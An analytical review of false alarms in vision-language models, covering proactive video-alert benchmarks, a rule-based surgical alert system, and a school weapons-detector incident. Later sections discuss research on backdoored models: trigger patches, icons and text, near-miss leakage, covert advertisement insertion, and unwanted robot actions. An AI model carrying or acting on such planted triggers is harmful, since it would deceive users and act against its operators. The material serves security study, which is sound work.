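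*OmniPro* (2026) separates recognising an event from deciding when to speak. In Probe mode, the researchers ask the model about each event twice, once 2 to 5 seconds before it and once within 3 seconds after it. The model must get both answers right, so one that always says "yes" scores zero. In Online mode, the model receives one instruction at the start and chooses when to respond. A response counts if its content is correct and it comes within 3 seconds before or after the event.

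MiniCPM-o 4.5, the only model tested in both modes, had an accuracy of 25.8% in Probe mode and an F1 score of 20.9% in Online mode, the highest of the three models tested in that mode. The paper concludes that Online mode is considerably harder, but on simple event alerts the model scored 44.2% in Online mode and only 18.2% in Probe mode. Besides the difference in metrics, a likely reason is that an alert 2.5 seconds early counts as correct in Online mode, while a "yes" 2.5 seconds early counts as an error in Probe mode. Most of the tasks also depend on sound, so the results are not purely visual.

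MiniCPM-o almost stopped working after a few minutes. Its online score was 29.1% for events in the first minute and 0.3% for events after the third minute. Restarting the model every minute or two might help, but it would erase the model's record of what it had already reported.

### Too many alerts or too few

Cui, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention*, compared eight general-purpose models with four that their developers had trained to speak up unprompted. The tasks included warning of car crashes, reporting crimes and noticing when an object disappears. Each response to a target event earns

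score = c × exp(−0.05 |t − τ|)

where c is the correctness of its content, from 0 to 1, t is the time of the response in seconds, and τ is the target time. A correct response ten seconds away from the target therefore scores 0.61. For each event, Cui and colleagues take the best response and divide its score by the number of responses the model gave, which penalises repetition.

The general-purpose models tended to repeat themselves. Qwen2.5-VL-3B responded three or more times in 53 of the 100 crash windows and scored 21.3 out of 100 on that task. Without the penalty, it would have scored 71.4. Models trained for the work tended to become too silent. MMDuet2 did not respond in any of the crash windows, and JoyVL missed 79% of them. Cui and colleagues suspect that training examples of silence outweighed examples of speech.

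Silence is only part of the explanation. Cui and colleagues calculate both a strict and a lenient score. The strict score gives no credit for a response before the first event, while the lenient score credits early responses to the nearest event.

| Crash warnings | Strict score | Lenient score | Windows with no response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B (general-purpose) | 29.2 | 68.8 | 64% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (general-purpose) | 15.8 | 15.8 | 82% |
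| JoyVL (trained to speak up) | 19.7 | 50.6 | 79% |
| MMDuet2 (trained to speak up) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% |

JoyVL must have given a correct warning for at least half of the crashes to reach a lenient score of 50.6, so it must have missed many windows by warning too early rather than by giving no warning. MMDuet2 seems to have given none in the windows it missed. But Qwen3.5-9B, which had no special training, missed slightly more windows than JoyVL, so the contrast between the two groups is a tendency with clear exceptions.

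Cui and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on new examples, giving more weight to those in which the model should speak. Its average lenient score rose from 28.6 to 42.1, but its average strict score, calculated from the published results for each task, fell from 24.6 to 22.3. On crash warnings, the lenient score rose from 41.8 to 87.6, while the strict score rose only from 30.9 to 32.9. The training seems to have taught the model mainly to speak sooner. This is probably good for a driver, since a lenient score of 87.6 corresponds to a correct warning less than three seconds from the target, but it would be a fault in a model told to report when a door has fully closed.

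This benchmark includes some videos in which the event the model is told to watch for never happens. MMDuet2 never responded on the disappearing-object task but still scored 26, which suggests that the object stays in view in about a quarter of the task's videos and that a model gets full marks on those for not responding. The main results combine these videos with the rest, so there is no separate false-alarm rate.

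### Rules that run outside the model

Instead of asking a model to interpret an instruction at every frame, a developer can turn it into an explicit rule. Xiang and Heiselman (2026), in *SurgStreamer*, did this for videos of gallbladder surgery, where a surgeon might ask for an alert when a particular instrument appears during a particular phase of the operation. The system has three parts:

1. A language model translates the request into a formal condition once, at the start. The condition names the instrument, the kind of event, the phase, and whether to report every occurrence or only the first.
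2. A vision network, trained on this type of operation, estimates every second which instruments are visible, which actions are under way and which phase the operation has reached.
3. A controller checks the condition against these estimates. For some requests it applies an exact rule, and for others it uses a small trained network that approximates the rule.

Write b(t) = 1 if the vision network judges the instrument visible at second t, and 0 if not. For the appearance of an instrument, the exact rule sends an alert at second t + 1 if

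b(t − 3) = b(t − 2) = b(t − 1) = 0 and b(t) = b(t + 1) = 1

To trigger an alert, the instrument must have been out of view for three seconds and then visible for two. A one-second false detection does not trigger an alert, and an instrument that vanishes for a second or two does not trigger another alert when it returns. In one operation, the surgeon's irrigator appeared at 8:35, during the wrong phase, and the system sent no alert. It appeared again at 14:59, during the right phase, and the system sent its alert at 15:00.

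On 12 complete operations, SurgStreamer had an average F1 score of 0.598 and produced 0.67 false alerts per hour for each active request. At that rate, ten simultaneous requests would produce about seven false alerts an hour. Half of the correct alerts came within a second of the event.

Xiang and Heiselman also compared it with OneStreamer-4B, a VLM for live video, on 240 clips of 75 seconds. Half the clips did not contain the requested event. In some of these, the instrument was visible throughout, so nothing new appeared. Without further training, OneStreamer sent an alert on 89% of them. It also sent an alert on every clip where the request named an instrument that the operation did not involve. This is the most direct evidence here that a VLM given a standing instruction can act on it when the trigger never occurs, though it comes from one small model with one prompt.

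SurgStreamer sent no alerts for those absent instruments, but it could not have sent any, because their names are not in its vocabulary. A harder test would use an instrument that is in the vocabulary but never comes into view, and Xiang and Heiselman did not run one. When the instrument was visible throughout, SurgStreamer sent a false alert on 16% of clips. Two fine-tuned versions of OneStreamer did better, at 2% and 7%, but partly because they sent too few alerts and missed real events as well.

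An explicit rule does not prevent hallucinated triggers, because it acts on whatever the vision network reports. In one clip, the network wrongly detected scissors at the start. When that detection ended, the system falsely reported that scissors had disappeared, 42 seconds before the real ones did. Because the request was for the first disappearance only, the system then ignored the real one. The design makes such errors easier to diagnose. In this case, the record shows that the controller responded correctly to a wrong estimate, so the error was in perception.

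The approach also covers only 7 instruments, 7 phases and 21 types of action, and it cannot express a request about suspicious behaviour. The main tests supplied the formal conditions directly, so they did not include translation errors. On operations from three other hospitals, the F1 score fell to 0.231. Retraining only the vision network raised it from 0.239 to 0.470 on a held-out set, which suggests that most of the loss came from perception rather than the rules.

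### Letting a model decline to judge

SurgStreamer can report that it is uncertain while evidence accumulates. A VLM could similarly decline to answer when an image doesn't show enough. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal et al., 2026) tested what makes models decline, using 900 questions that the accompanying images cannot answer. The table gives the percentage of questions that each model declined, with and without an instruction to refuse if the image lacks enough evidence. The last two columns show the same models after fine-tuning on example responses.

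| | No instruction | With instruction | Fine-tuned, no instruction | Fine-tuned, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9 | 40.9 | 87.7 | 99.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6 | 65.4 | 90.3 | 98.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7 | 65.0 | 94.9 | 99.9 |

The instruction helped, but its effect depended on details that should not matter. Placing it after the question instead of before lowered refusals by about 8 points for the two InternVL models and raised them by 15 points for Qwen. A vaguer instruction to refuse anything the model "should not" answer worked better on InternVL3-2B than the one about evidence. That model may have become more likely to refuse without becoming better at detecting what is missing from an image.

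Fine-tuning had a larger effect, but up to 31% of the fine-tuned models' responses combined a refusal with an attempt to answer. With another training method, the figure reached 33%. These responses are as hard for a monitoring program to act on as the mixed answers in *PVFH-Bench*.

Suresh and colleagues checked for unwarranted refusals by asking each model to explain what was in each of 176 images. No model refused any of these requests, before or after training. This rules out a model that refuses everything, but the check is easy to pass because any image allows some description. All 900 test questions were unanswerable, so a model could score almost perfectly by refusing every specific question and answering every general one. A fairer control would ask equally specific questions that the images do answer. Without it, the high refusal rates after training don't show how often the models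 would wrongly refuse specific questions. A camera operator needs to know this too, because a model that declines to judge clear images will miss real triggers.

### A false alarm at a school

The damage from a false alarm also depends on how people respond to it. At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, armed police came even though safety staff had already cancelled the alert. A gun detector had misrecognized an object, but a VLM hallucination could have caused the same events if the VLM had been connected to the same procedure.

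The student, Taki Allen, told The Baltimore Banner that he had finished a bag of crisps after football practice and put the bag in his pocket. Minutes later, he said, officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed and searched him, and found only the bag.

Four students sued in November 2026. According to Matthews, they sued Omnilert, the county, school officials and police officers, and they allege that officers ordered the teenagers onto their knees at gunpoint. In *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*, Griffith (2026) quotes their further allegation that the schools used the system with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts".

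The Baltimore Banner reported that the state's inspector general for education found no sign of racial bias in the alert. Allen's grandfather disputes that finding.

The inspector general also looked at why the cancellation failed. Fifteen people received the alert, ten of them in the police department, so the cancellation had to reach all of them too. The principal opened the video from a text message and enlarged the image. The report found that zooming in on the student's hand on a phone could cause someone to overlook the cancellation text. The principal noticed it only after speaking to police, who had by then cleared the school grounds.

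The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and train senior staff and police twice a year. The district agreed. Its procedure already said to call police only after safety staff had validated an alert, but the principal could still act on the original message after staff had cancelled the alert.

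## Trained behaviour that fires without its trigger

A developer can also teach a model a conditional behaviour through training examples, without stating the condition. The model then has to learn the trigger from the examples, and it may learn a broader trigger than the developer intended, or a different feature that happened to accompany the trigger in training.

### Why researchers train models with a trigger

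Most of this work comes from computer security. An attacker could train a backdoor into an open model and publish it as an ordinary one. People who downloaded it would notice nothing until the trigger appeared. Researchers build such models to find out how serious the threat is.

The same models are useful for studying false alarms, because the researcher chose the trigger and so knows when the behaviour should occur. Outside the laboratory, researchers often do not know this. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes language models that misbehave only in certain contexts, and compares this to a backdoor accidentally learned from training data. Nobody chose the trigger here, so investigators have to find it before they can say which activations are spurious.

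Some researchers prefer to study a harmless behaviour. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined a text model that switches from English to French after a Latin phrase. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because training on harmful behaviour can make a model behave worse even without the trigger. This would also make false alarms harder to count, since a harmful answer to an ordinary prompt could be a spurious activation or a sign of general decline. The cause of an unexpected switch to French is easier to identify.

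### What a success rate leaves out

Papers on backdoors usually report an attack success rate, which is the same as the hit rate, so a model that fires on every input scores 100%. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) describes it as one of two standard measures, along with clean accuracy, which measures how well the model does its normal task on inputs without the trigger.

In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Chang, Kanhere and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL to answer "clown" to any question about an image that contained a certain noise-like patch. When 20% of the training examples contained the patch, the model said "clown" for 96.2% of test images with the patch and 94.0% of those without it. The patch made almost no difference to the model's answers, even though the attack success rate was 96.2%.

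Clean accuracy exposed this failure, because it fell to 4.6%. It can miss smaller ones. *Understanding Backdoor Attacks in Scene Graph Generation via Global Context Pathway* (2026) deals with models that list the relations between objects in an image, such as a man riding a horse. If the behaviour concerns only a few pairs of objects, it can misfire on those pairs while the overall score stays high. The paper therefore counts false activations on clean images separately and subtracts them:

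ΔASR = success rate with the trigger − false activation rate without it

For the patch, this gives 96.2 − 94.0 = 2.2 percentage points.

A model can also learn something that accompanies the trigger instead of the trigger. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), researchers trained face-recognition models to name the wrong person when somebody wore a certain accessory. When the accessory was earrings, the models also misidentified people who weren't wearing any. The researchers suggest that because earrings sit off the face, the models learned facial features from the altered photographs instead.

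### Robots that report a missing knife

Zhan and colleagues measured false alarms in two simulated households. In the first, the trigger was the knife that the robot should put on the sofa. In the second, it was a vase that the robot should pick up and drop on the floor. Each household had 100 test scenarios with the trigger and 100 without it. The false triggering rate is defined as

FTR = trigger-free scenarios in which the model writes the reasoning that belongs to the trigger / all trigger-free scenarios

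The table shows results after ordinary fine-tuning on a mix of normal chores and examples of the triggered behaviour. "Success" means the robot completed the trained plan when the trigger was present.

| | Knife: success | Knife: false triggering | Vase: success | Vase: false triggering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 47.6% | 7.0% | 40.2% | 22.5% |
| InternVL3-8B | 46.5% | 50.0% | 69.0% | 81.3% |
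| GPT-4o | 32.4% | 10.0% | 55.8% | 19.5% |

With the knife, Qwen2-VL and InternVL3 had almost the same success rate, but InternVL3 had seven times the false triggering rate. With the vase, InternVL3 had both the highest success rate in the table and the highest false triggering rate, reporting a vase in four out of five homes without one. Someone who compared the models on success alone would therefore have picked InternVL3 for the vase.

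The success and false-triggering rates count different things, so subtracting one from the other would be a mistake. A success requires the robot to finish a plan of several steps, while a false triggering requires only a sentence. GPT-4o's figures are also hard to compare with the others because it was trained using a different procedure. A rate such as 22.5% is impossible with exactly 100 scenarios, so the denominators must differ from the stated number.

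Training on matched scenes with and without the trigger reduced the false triggering rate to zero for the two open models in both households. With only about 100 scenarios, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. In a further test, the behaviour also fired 92.3% of the time when the knife lay somewhere unusual, such as a garden or a bathroom. The robot therefore did not need a kitchen to react to a knife, but this result does not show that it would ignore a garden without one.

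The false triggering rate also depends on how long the robot works. One false sentence anywhere in a chore is enough to count, so if the model had an independent chance p of writing it at each of n steps, the rate would be

FTR = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Successful training runs in the vase household took about ten steps, so a rate of 81.3% over a whole run corresponds to about 15% per step if the steps are independent. They are not really independent, because the model reads its earlier observations, but the example shows how much the rate depends on the unit counted. *CIS-BA* (2025), a study of object detectors, reports a "false trigger rate" that counts single video frames. A rate of 15% per frame could describe much the same behaviour as 81% over a whole run.

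### A perception error or a learned phrase

A model that writes "I see a knife" in a room without one may have learned the sentence as part of the behaviour, much as people learn to start a letter with "Dear". So the sentence may not reflect a perception error, even though it looks like one. The strange phrase "KNIFE law" in the published example presumably comes from the training examples. If something else in the scene triggers the behaviour, the model would write this opening whether or not it had detected anything like a knife.

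On the first reading, the false alarm is a hallucinated trigger. On the second, the behaviour activates without any judgement about whether the trigger is present, and the sentence is a result of that activation. Even if the sentence isn't based on the image, it may help cause the robot's movement, because the model chooses its action after writing it.

The published results don't settle whether the false reports are a learned phrase or whether training biased the language model towards interpreting ambiguous shapes as knives. In the two open models, ordinary fine-tuning changed only the language model, so the vision encoder produced the same output for a given knife-free frame before and after training. The false reports must therefore come from what the language model learned to do with that output, which is consistent with either explanation.

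All three models had lower false triggering rates in the knife household, where the simulator draws a numbered box around every task-related object. Making objects easier to see should reduce perception errors more than it reduces repetition of a learned phrase, so the lower rates are some evidence that the false triggers come from perception errors. This evidence is weak because the two households also differ in the trigger, the prompt and the available actions.

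InternVL3's performance on normal chores suggests that the sentence did not always stop the robot from finishing. In the vase household, the model completed 24% of chores after training on chores alone and 16% after the trigger training. If false reports had occurred at random and always made the chore fail, only about 24% × 18.7% = 4.5% would have succeeded. Some robots may have written about a vase and then carried on with the chore. Or most false reports may have come in long runs where the robot was struggling and would have failed anyway.

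Better evidence would come from changing the image or the question while keeping the trained model the same:

| Test on the same knife-free scenes | If the model misperceives a knife | If it has learned a phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Ask it to list the visible objects, with no chore to do | It lists a knife | It lists no knife |
| Cover the object that most resembles a knife | Most false reports stop | Most continue |
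| Keep the chore but replace the frame with a blank one | Most false reports stop | Many may continue |

None of these tests is decisive alone. A model might describe the room correctly when asked directly and still misperceive it during a chore. It would also help to know how often a model trained only on chores reports a knife in the same rooms, but Zhan and colleagues give no false triggering rate for such models. A high rate would point to ordinary object hallucination, while a low rate would show that the trigger training had created the problem, but not which of the two errors it had created.

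An experimenter could test whether the false report of a knife affects the action by replacing it with "I see no knife" before the model chooses what to do. If the robot still started the trained plan, the false report would not be necessary for the false alarm. Probes might also help, but in the French-switching model they still classified the internal state as English through most of the later layers, although the model was about to write in French.

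### Near-misses that set off the behaviour

A room without a knife is a fairly easy case. Chang and colleagues wanted to know what happens when an image contains something close to the trigger, and they call an activation on such an input trigger leakage. Their measure, the neighbour leakage rate, is

NLR(t) = (1 / |D_N|) · Σ 1[π(f(Tₙ(x), q)) = a*]

NLR is a false-alarm rate measured only on near-misses. Here t is the true trigger, n is a near-miss, and Tₙ(x) is the image x with the near-miss added. The user's question is q, and the model is f. The function π turns the model's output into an action, and a* is the trained behaviour. The term in square brackets is 1 when the behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over the test set D_N.

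They tested three kinds of trigger on questions about everyday images: a small emoji-like icon, a patch, and a short text drawn into the image. Each had two near-misses, such as a similar icon or a slightly misspelled word. The table shows how often the model said "clown" when 3% of the training examples contained the trigger.

| | True trigger | Clean image | First near-miss | Second near-miss |
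|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icon | 99.4% | 1.4% | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| Text | 98.6% | 1.4% | 90.4% | 94.4% |
| Patch | 79.8% | 64.2% | 82.4% | 78.8% |

The model's behaviour depended on whether the image contained an icon of the same general kind as the trigger, and scarcely at all on which icon it was. The trigger still scores almost perfectly on the standard measures. The model fired on nearly every image with the trigger icon and on hardly any clean images, and its clean accuracy was 72.4%, about the same as in a run where it had not learned the behaviour. The success rate was 98.0 points higher than the false-alarm rate on clean images, but roughly equal to the rate on near-misses.

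The 99% figure is based on only two near-misses per trigger, so it does not describe icons in general. Chang and colleagues present the icon and patch variants as a stress test because there is no agreed way to measure how similar two icons are.

The 2020 face-recognition study had found the same problem with real objects. Its researchers trained models to react to a bandana, then photographed people in 26 other accessories, including hats, scarves and headbands. More than half of the accessories set off the behaviour over 50% of the time. Models trained to react to sunglasses did much better, averaging 20%, and only one of 15 new pairs of sunglasses set them off at all. The researchers traced this to three people who wore glasses in the ordinary training photographs. Without those three people, all 15 pairs set off the behaviour every time.

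It is hard to tell what kind of error a leaked activation is. With a written rule, one can check whether a model misread the image or the rule, but a trained model has only examples from which to learn the condition. If they never include a second icon without the behaviour, "any small icon" fits them as well as "this icon". The model may then have seen the near-miss accurately and followed the condition it learned. The answer "clown" doesn't show what the model took the icon to be, so these results establish that false alarms occur, but not how many involve a hallucinated trigger.

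### How far the region of activation extends

Similarity is easier to measure in text, because one can count the character changes needed to turn one string into another. Chang and colleagues call this count the edit distance and measured how often the behaviour fired as it increased.

When 1% of the training examples contained the trigger, the model did not learn the behaviour. At 10%, it produced the behaviour almost every time on the exact trigger text, and about 35% of the time on strings nine edits away. The rate on those strings rose to above 50% when 30% of the examples contained the trigger, and to about 77% when half did. A higher share of examples with the trigger therefore widened the range of text that set off the behaviour.

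Nine edits can replace most of a short word, so the model may be responding less to the spelling than to lettering in a certain style and place. Clean images don't test this because they have no added lettering. Images with an unrelated word in the same style would be a better comparison.

Chang and colleagues explain the broad region by looking at the visual tokens that reach the language model. For each variant v of the text, they subtracted the representation of the clean image from that of the same image with the text added:

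Δz_v = z_v − z_clean

In a two-dimensional plot of these differences, the exact trigger and its near-misses overlapped heavily. If the language model receives nearly the same input in both cases, anything it learns to do for one will tend to carry over to the other. But points that overlap in two dimensions may be far apart in others. In other training runs, the same kind of model learned to ignore most near-misses, so the visual tokens must preserve some of the difference.

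Work on text models supports the idea that internal similarity matters. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, studied models that had learned to answer in capital letters when an instruction told them to. They tried other instructions and ranked them by how often each one produced capitals. They then compared this ranking with two kinds of similarity to the training condition:

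| Rank correlation with the rate of capitals | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the model's internal states | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Similarity of the instructions' text | −0.24 | −0.19 |

For a second behaviour, giving harmful answers, similarity of wording did predict the results (0.67 and 0.51), but internal similarity again did better (0.89 and 0.77). Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that these correlations don't establish that internal similarity causes the behaviour. If it does, the inputs most likely to cause a false positive may not be those that look most like the trigger to a person.

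The meaning of a prompt doesn't reliably predict whether a trained behaviour will fire, either. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a text model learned to give risky advice in a context marked by a special token. The model often still gave the bad advice when the instruction containing the token was negated, though the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs. If visual triggers work similarly, a sign with a crossed-out knife might set off a behaviour trained to fire on knives, but none of these studies tested that.

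### Image editing and robot planning

Saying "clown" is harmless, so Chang and colleagues also tested models whose output software could carry out. In the first task, a model writes a short program to edit a picture, and a trigger word in the picture makes it add a joker emoji or blur the background. In the second, it writes a plan for a robot, and a trigger word makes it add an unwanted placing or freezing action. An activation means the program or plan contained the trained operation.

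| | Exact word | No word | One character changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing, emoji: InternVL | 92% | 0% | 76% |
| Editing, emoji: Qwen2.5-VL | 100% | 0% | 76% |
| Editing, blur: InternVL | 60% | 4% | 72% |
| Editing, blur: Qwen2.5-VL | 76% | 0% | 72% |
| Robot, freezing: InternVL | 88% | 0% | 76% |
| Robot, freezing: Qwen2.5-VL | 96% | 4% | 80% |
| Robot, placing: InternVL | 12% | 0% | 12% |
| Robot, placing: Qwen2.5-VL | 4% | 0% | 4% |

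In the first six rows, a misspelled word set off the behaviour in roughly three quarters of cases, while pictures without a word almost never did. Neighbour leakage is low in the last two rows only because the models barely learned the behaviour, so a low leakage rate means little unless the success rate is high.

Nearly all the published rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests small samples of 25 test inputs per condition. A result of 76% would then be 19 out of 25, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 90%. The 0% results are compatible with true rates of up to about 11%. InternVL blurred the background more often for a misspelled word than for the correct one, but the difference may have been only three pictures. The general pattern is much better supported than any single figure because it appears in both tasks and both models.

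### Triggers defined by a concept

Whether an activation on a different object is false depends on which objects the developer intended as triggers. Zhan and colleagues meant their robot to react to any vase, and present its reactions to vases of different shapes as successes. If they had chosen one particular vase as the trigger, the same reactions would have been leakage. Some triggers are broader still, and even the developer may be unable to say exactly which inputs they cover.

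In *Hidden Ads*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained three small VLMs to add an advertisement to an otherwise normal answer only when the image or question concerned food and the user asked for a recommendation. Other versions used cars or animals instead of food. Each cell below gives the hit rate, then the precision, which is the share of advertisements that appeared when they were supposed to.

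| | Food | Cars | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 97%, 98% | 86%, 88% | 94%, 99% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 96%, 98% | 74%, 87% | 92%, 94% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97%, 97% | 73%, 78% | 92%, 97% |

More than a fifth of Qwen3-VL's car advertisements appeared without the trigger, but its false-alarm rate was probably low because the trigger was rare. If 12% of the 800 test inputs met the car condition, as in training, the model produced about 20 false advertisements on the 704 inputs that did not meet it, a false-alarm rate of about 3%.

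Training produced far fewer false alarms than an instruction did. When Yao and colleagues put the food rule in Qwen3-VL's prompt instead of training the model on it, the hit rate was 90% but the precision was only 69%, so almost a third of the model's advertisements were false alarms.

They also tested InternVL3-2B on 200 inputs for each of several combinations. When the user asked for a recommendation but neither the image nor the question concerned food, the model advertised 2% of the time. With no food and no such request, it never advertised. When only the image concerned food, it advertised 76% of the time, compared with 87% when only the question did and 98% when both did. This comparison leaves out a picture of food with an ordinary question, which would show whether the model needed the request for a recommendation.

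These rates depend on what counts as food. Yao and colleagues first searched the text for more than 50 words, such as "fruit" and "coffee". If none appeared, they asked GPT-4o whether prepared human food was visible or "the context food-related". A question about fruit on a tree would count because it contains a listed word, even though the fruit hasn't been prepared. A picture of an empty restaurant might count, depending on whether GPT-4o judged the context to be food-related. The same procedure labelled the training and test examples, so a low false-alarm rate partly measures how well the model learned to match these labels.

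Two of the models did even better on new images, with F1 scores of at least 99%. But the new images came from collections of dishes, road scenes and animals, which contain few doubtful cases.

In *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models*, Shen, Lyu and colleagues (2025) used an explicit threshold to decide whether a trigger was present. A classifier scores each image from 0 to 1 for a concept such as "dog", and the concept counts as present if the score reaches the threshold. They set the threshold to select a chosen share of the training images, so it does not mark the point at which people would say a picture contains a dog. A picture just below it may show a small or partly hidden dog. If the behaviour fires on that picture, it counts as a false alarm under the threshold, although anyone looking at the picture would consider the activation correct.

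*Hidden Ads* labels one example, from the version with a written rule, "Hallucinated Trigger". A user shows Qwen3-VL a fuzzy television picture and asks it to recommend a better television. The model reasons that the image has "food" logos and mentions "The Chef Jeff Project", and adds the food advertisement. But *The Chef Jeff Project* is a real cookery series, so the title may have been on the screen. If it was, the model read the image correctly and applied "food-related" more broadly than Yao and colleagues did.

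## Telling poor discrimination from readiness to fire

A model that often fires without its trigger may be bad at telling whether the trigger is present, or it may be quite good at this but fire on slight evidence. Better training might fix the first problem. Raising the threshold for firing would reduce the second but cause more misses. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perceptual decisions, uses the hit rate and the false-alarm rate to estimate discrimination and readiness to fire separately.

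### Two distributions and a threshold

The theory treats each image as giving the model some amount of evidence that the trigger is present. Images with a knife usually give more evidence than images without one, but a knife half hidden under a towel may give less than a shiny spoon. The model fires whenever the evidence exceeds its threshold. Because the two ranges of evidence overlap, the model will miss some knives, fire on some spoons, or both, wherever the threshold lies.

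In the simplest version, the evidence follows two bell-shaped (normal) distributions with the same spread, one for trigger-present images and one for trigger-absent images. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks. The model needs a lot of evidence to fire when c is positive and little when it is negative.

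Nobody can observe these distributions directly, but the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F show where the threshold cuts each one. The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve: z(p) is the point that has a share p of the curve below it. So z(0.5) = 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. The two measures are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A model that fires on 84% of images that contain the trigger and 16% of images that don't has d′ = 1 − (−1) = 2 and c = 0. A model with rates of 50% and 2.3% has d′ = 0 − (−2) = 2 and c = 1, so it discriminates equally well but fires less readily. A d′ of 0 means the model does no better than chance. As a rough guide, *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) equates a d′ of 1 with 69% accuracy on a balanced test, 2 with 84% and 3 with 93%.

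Applying the formulas to results from earlier sections gives the following values.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B-MPO on adversarial POPE | 95.9% | 33.7% | 2.16 | −0.66 |
| PaliGemma-3B on adversarial POPE | 77.3% | 5.2% | 2.37 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, worker near against worker far | 84.5% | 74.1% | 0.37 | −0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, worker near against no worker | 84.5% | 11.0% | 2.24 | 0.11 |

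The two POPE models tell presence from absence about equally well, and the large gap between their false-alarm rates comes mostly from the criterion. The two Qwen rows, from Zhou's construction scenes, use the same hits but different trigger-absent images, so d′ and the false-alarm rate both depend on which trigger-absent images the experimenter chooses. *GeoContext* (2026) uses this dependence when testing whether VLMs confirm false claims about a location. It varies the distance between the false and true locations and reports how far apart they must be before a model can distinguish them reliably.

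### A worked example with damaged buildings

*FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) applies the theory to a VLM that judges earthquake damage. Qwen2.5-VL-7B first writes a damage report from photographs of a building. It then reads this report alongside similar past cases and safety rules, and labels the building green, yellow or red. Red means unsafe, so an unsafe building is the trigger and a red label is an activation. The model labeled red 10 of the 37 unsafe buildings in the test and none of the 28 others.

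A false-alarm rate of zero causes a problem, because z(0) is minus infinity. The usual remedy, called the log-linear correction, adds a half to each count and one to each total:

H = (10 + 0.5) / (37 + 1) = 0.276, so z(H) = −0.594

F = (0 + 0.5) / (28 + 1) = 0.017, so z(F) = −2.114

d′ = −0.594 − (−2.114) = 1.52

c = −½ (−0.594 − 2.114) = 1.35

On these figures, the model could distinguish unsafe buildings moderately well but needed a lot of evidence before it would call one unsafe.

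Zhou then tried to lower the criterion without retraining the model. Since fear tends to make people more cautious, Zhou recorded the model's average activations for frightening scenes and subtracted the average for neutral ones. None of the scenes showed damaged buildings. Zhou then added half of this difference to the model's activations while it judged the buildings, a technique called steering. This raised the hit rate from 27.0% to 75.7%. The model now flagged 28 unsafe buildings and 10 safe ones.

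| | Unsafe buildings flagged (of 37) | Others flagged (of 28) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 10 | 0 | 1.52 | 1.35 |
| Fear direction added | 28 | 10 | 1.03 | −0.16 |
| Fear direction subtracted | 0 | 0 | −0.11 | 2.17 |
| Random direction of the same size added | 12 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| No steering, lower cut-off for red | 25 | 13 | 0.53 | −0.18 |

Adding the fear direction lowered c by 1.515 and d′ by 0.493. Adding the random direction changed the number of red labels much less, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the fear result.

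### Why more hits did not mean better sight

Steering raised the false-alarm rate from zero to 36%. If it had made the model better at recognising damage, the model could have flagged more unsafe buildings without flagging so many safe ones.

The last row of the table gives the clearest evidence. Zhou took the probabilities that the unsteered model had assigned to "red" and lowered the cut-off until 38 buildings were classified as red. The published d′ and c imply that 25 of these were hits and 13 were false alarms. Lowering the cut-off didn't change the model's processing of the images, yet it added 15 hits, compared with 18 from steering.

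As on POPE, a higher F1 score doesn't necessarily mean better discrimination. Steering raised the average F1 score across the three labels by 0.174, but more than half of the test buildings were unsafe, so answering "red" more often was enough to raise the score.

Zhou argues that steering is better than lowering the cut-off, because d′ was 1.03 with steering and 0.53 with the lower cut-off. In the construction study, Zhou counted a fix as an improvement only if it gave fewer false alarms than changing the cut-off would at the same hit rate. Steering might pass that test here, but its advantage of three more hits and three fewer false alarms is too small to rely on.

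The fall in d′ is just as fragile. If the unsteered model had made one false alarm instead of none, its d′ would have been 1.03, the same as after steering. The random direction lowered d′ more than the fear direction did, mainly because it raised the number of false alarms from zero to two. The data therefore support a large shift in the criterion and give no sign of better discrimination, but they don't establish that discrimination got worse. The value of −0.11 for the subtracted direction is even less informative, because a model that never answers "red" gives no information about which buildings it could tell apart.

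Perfect hit rates cause the same difficulty. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), Claude Fable 5 caught every generated portrait, and its d′ was 5.50 with an arbitrary cap in place of infinity but 3.41 with the log-linear correction. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), every model had a hit rate near 100%, so differences in d′ reflected only differences in false alarms. A test can separate sensitivity from criterion only if it is hard enough to keep the hit and false-alarm rates away from 0% and 100%.

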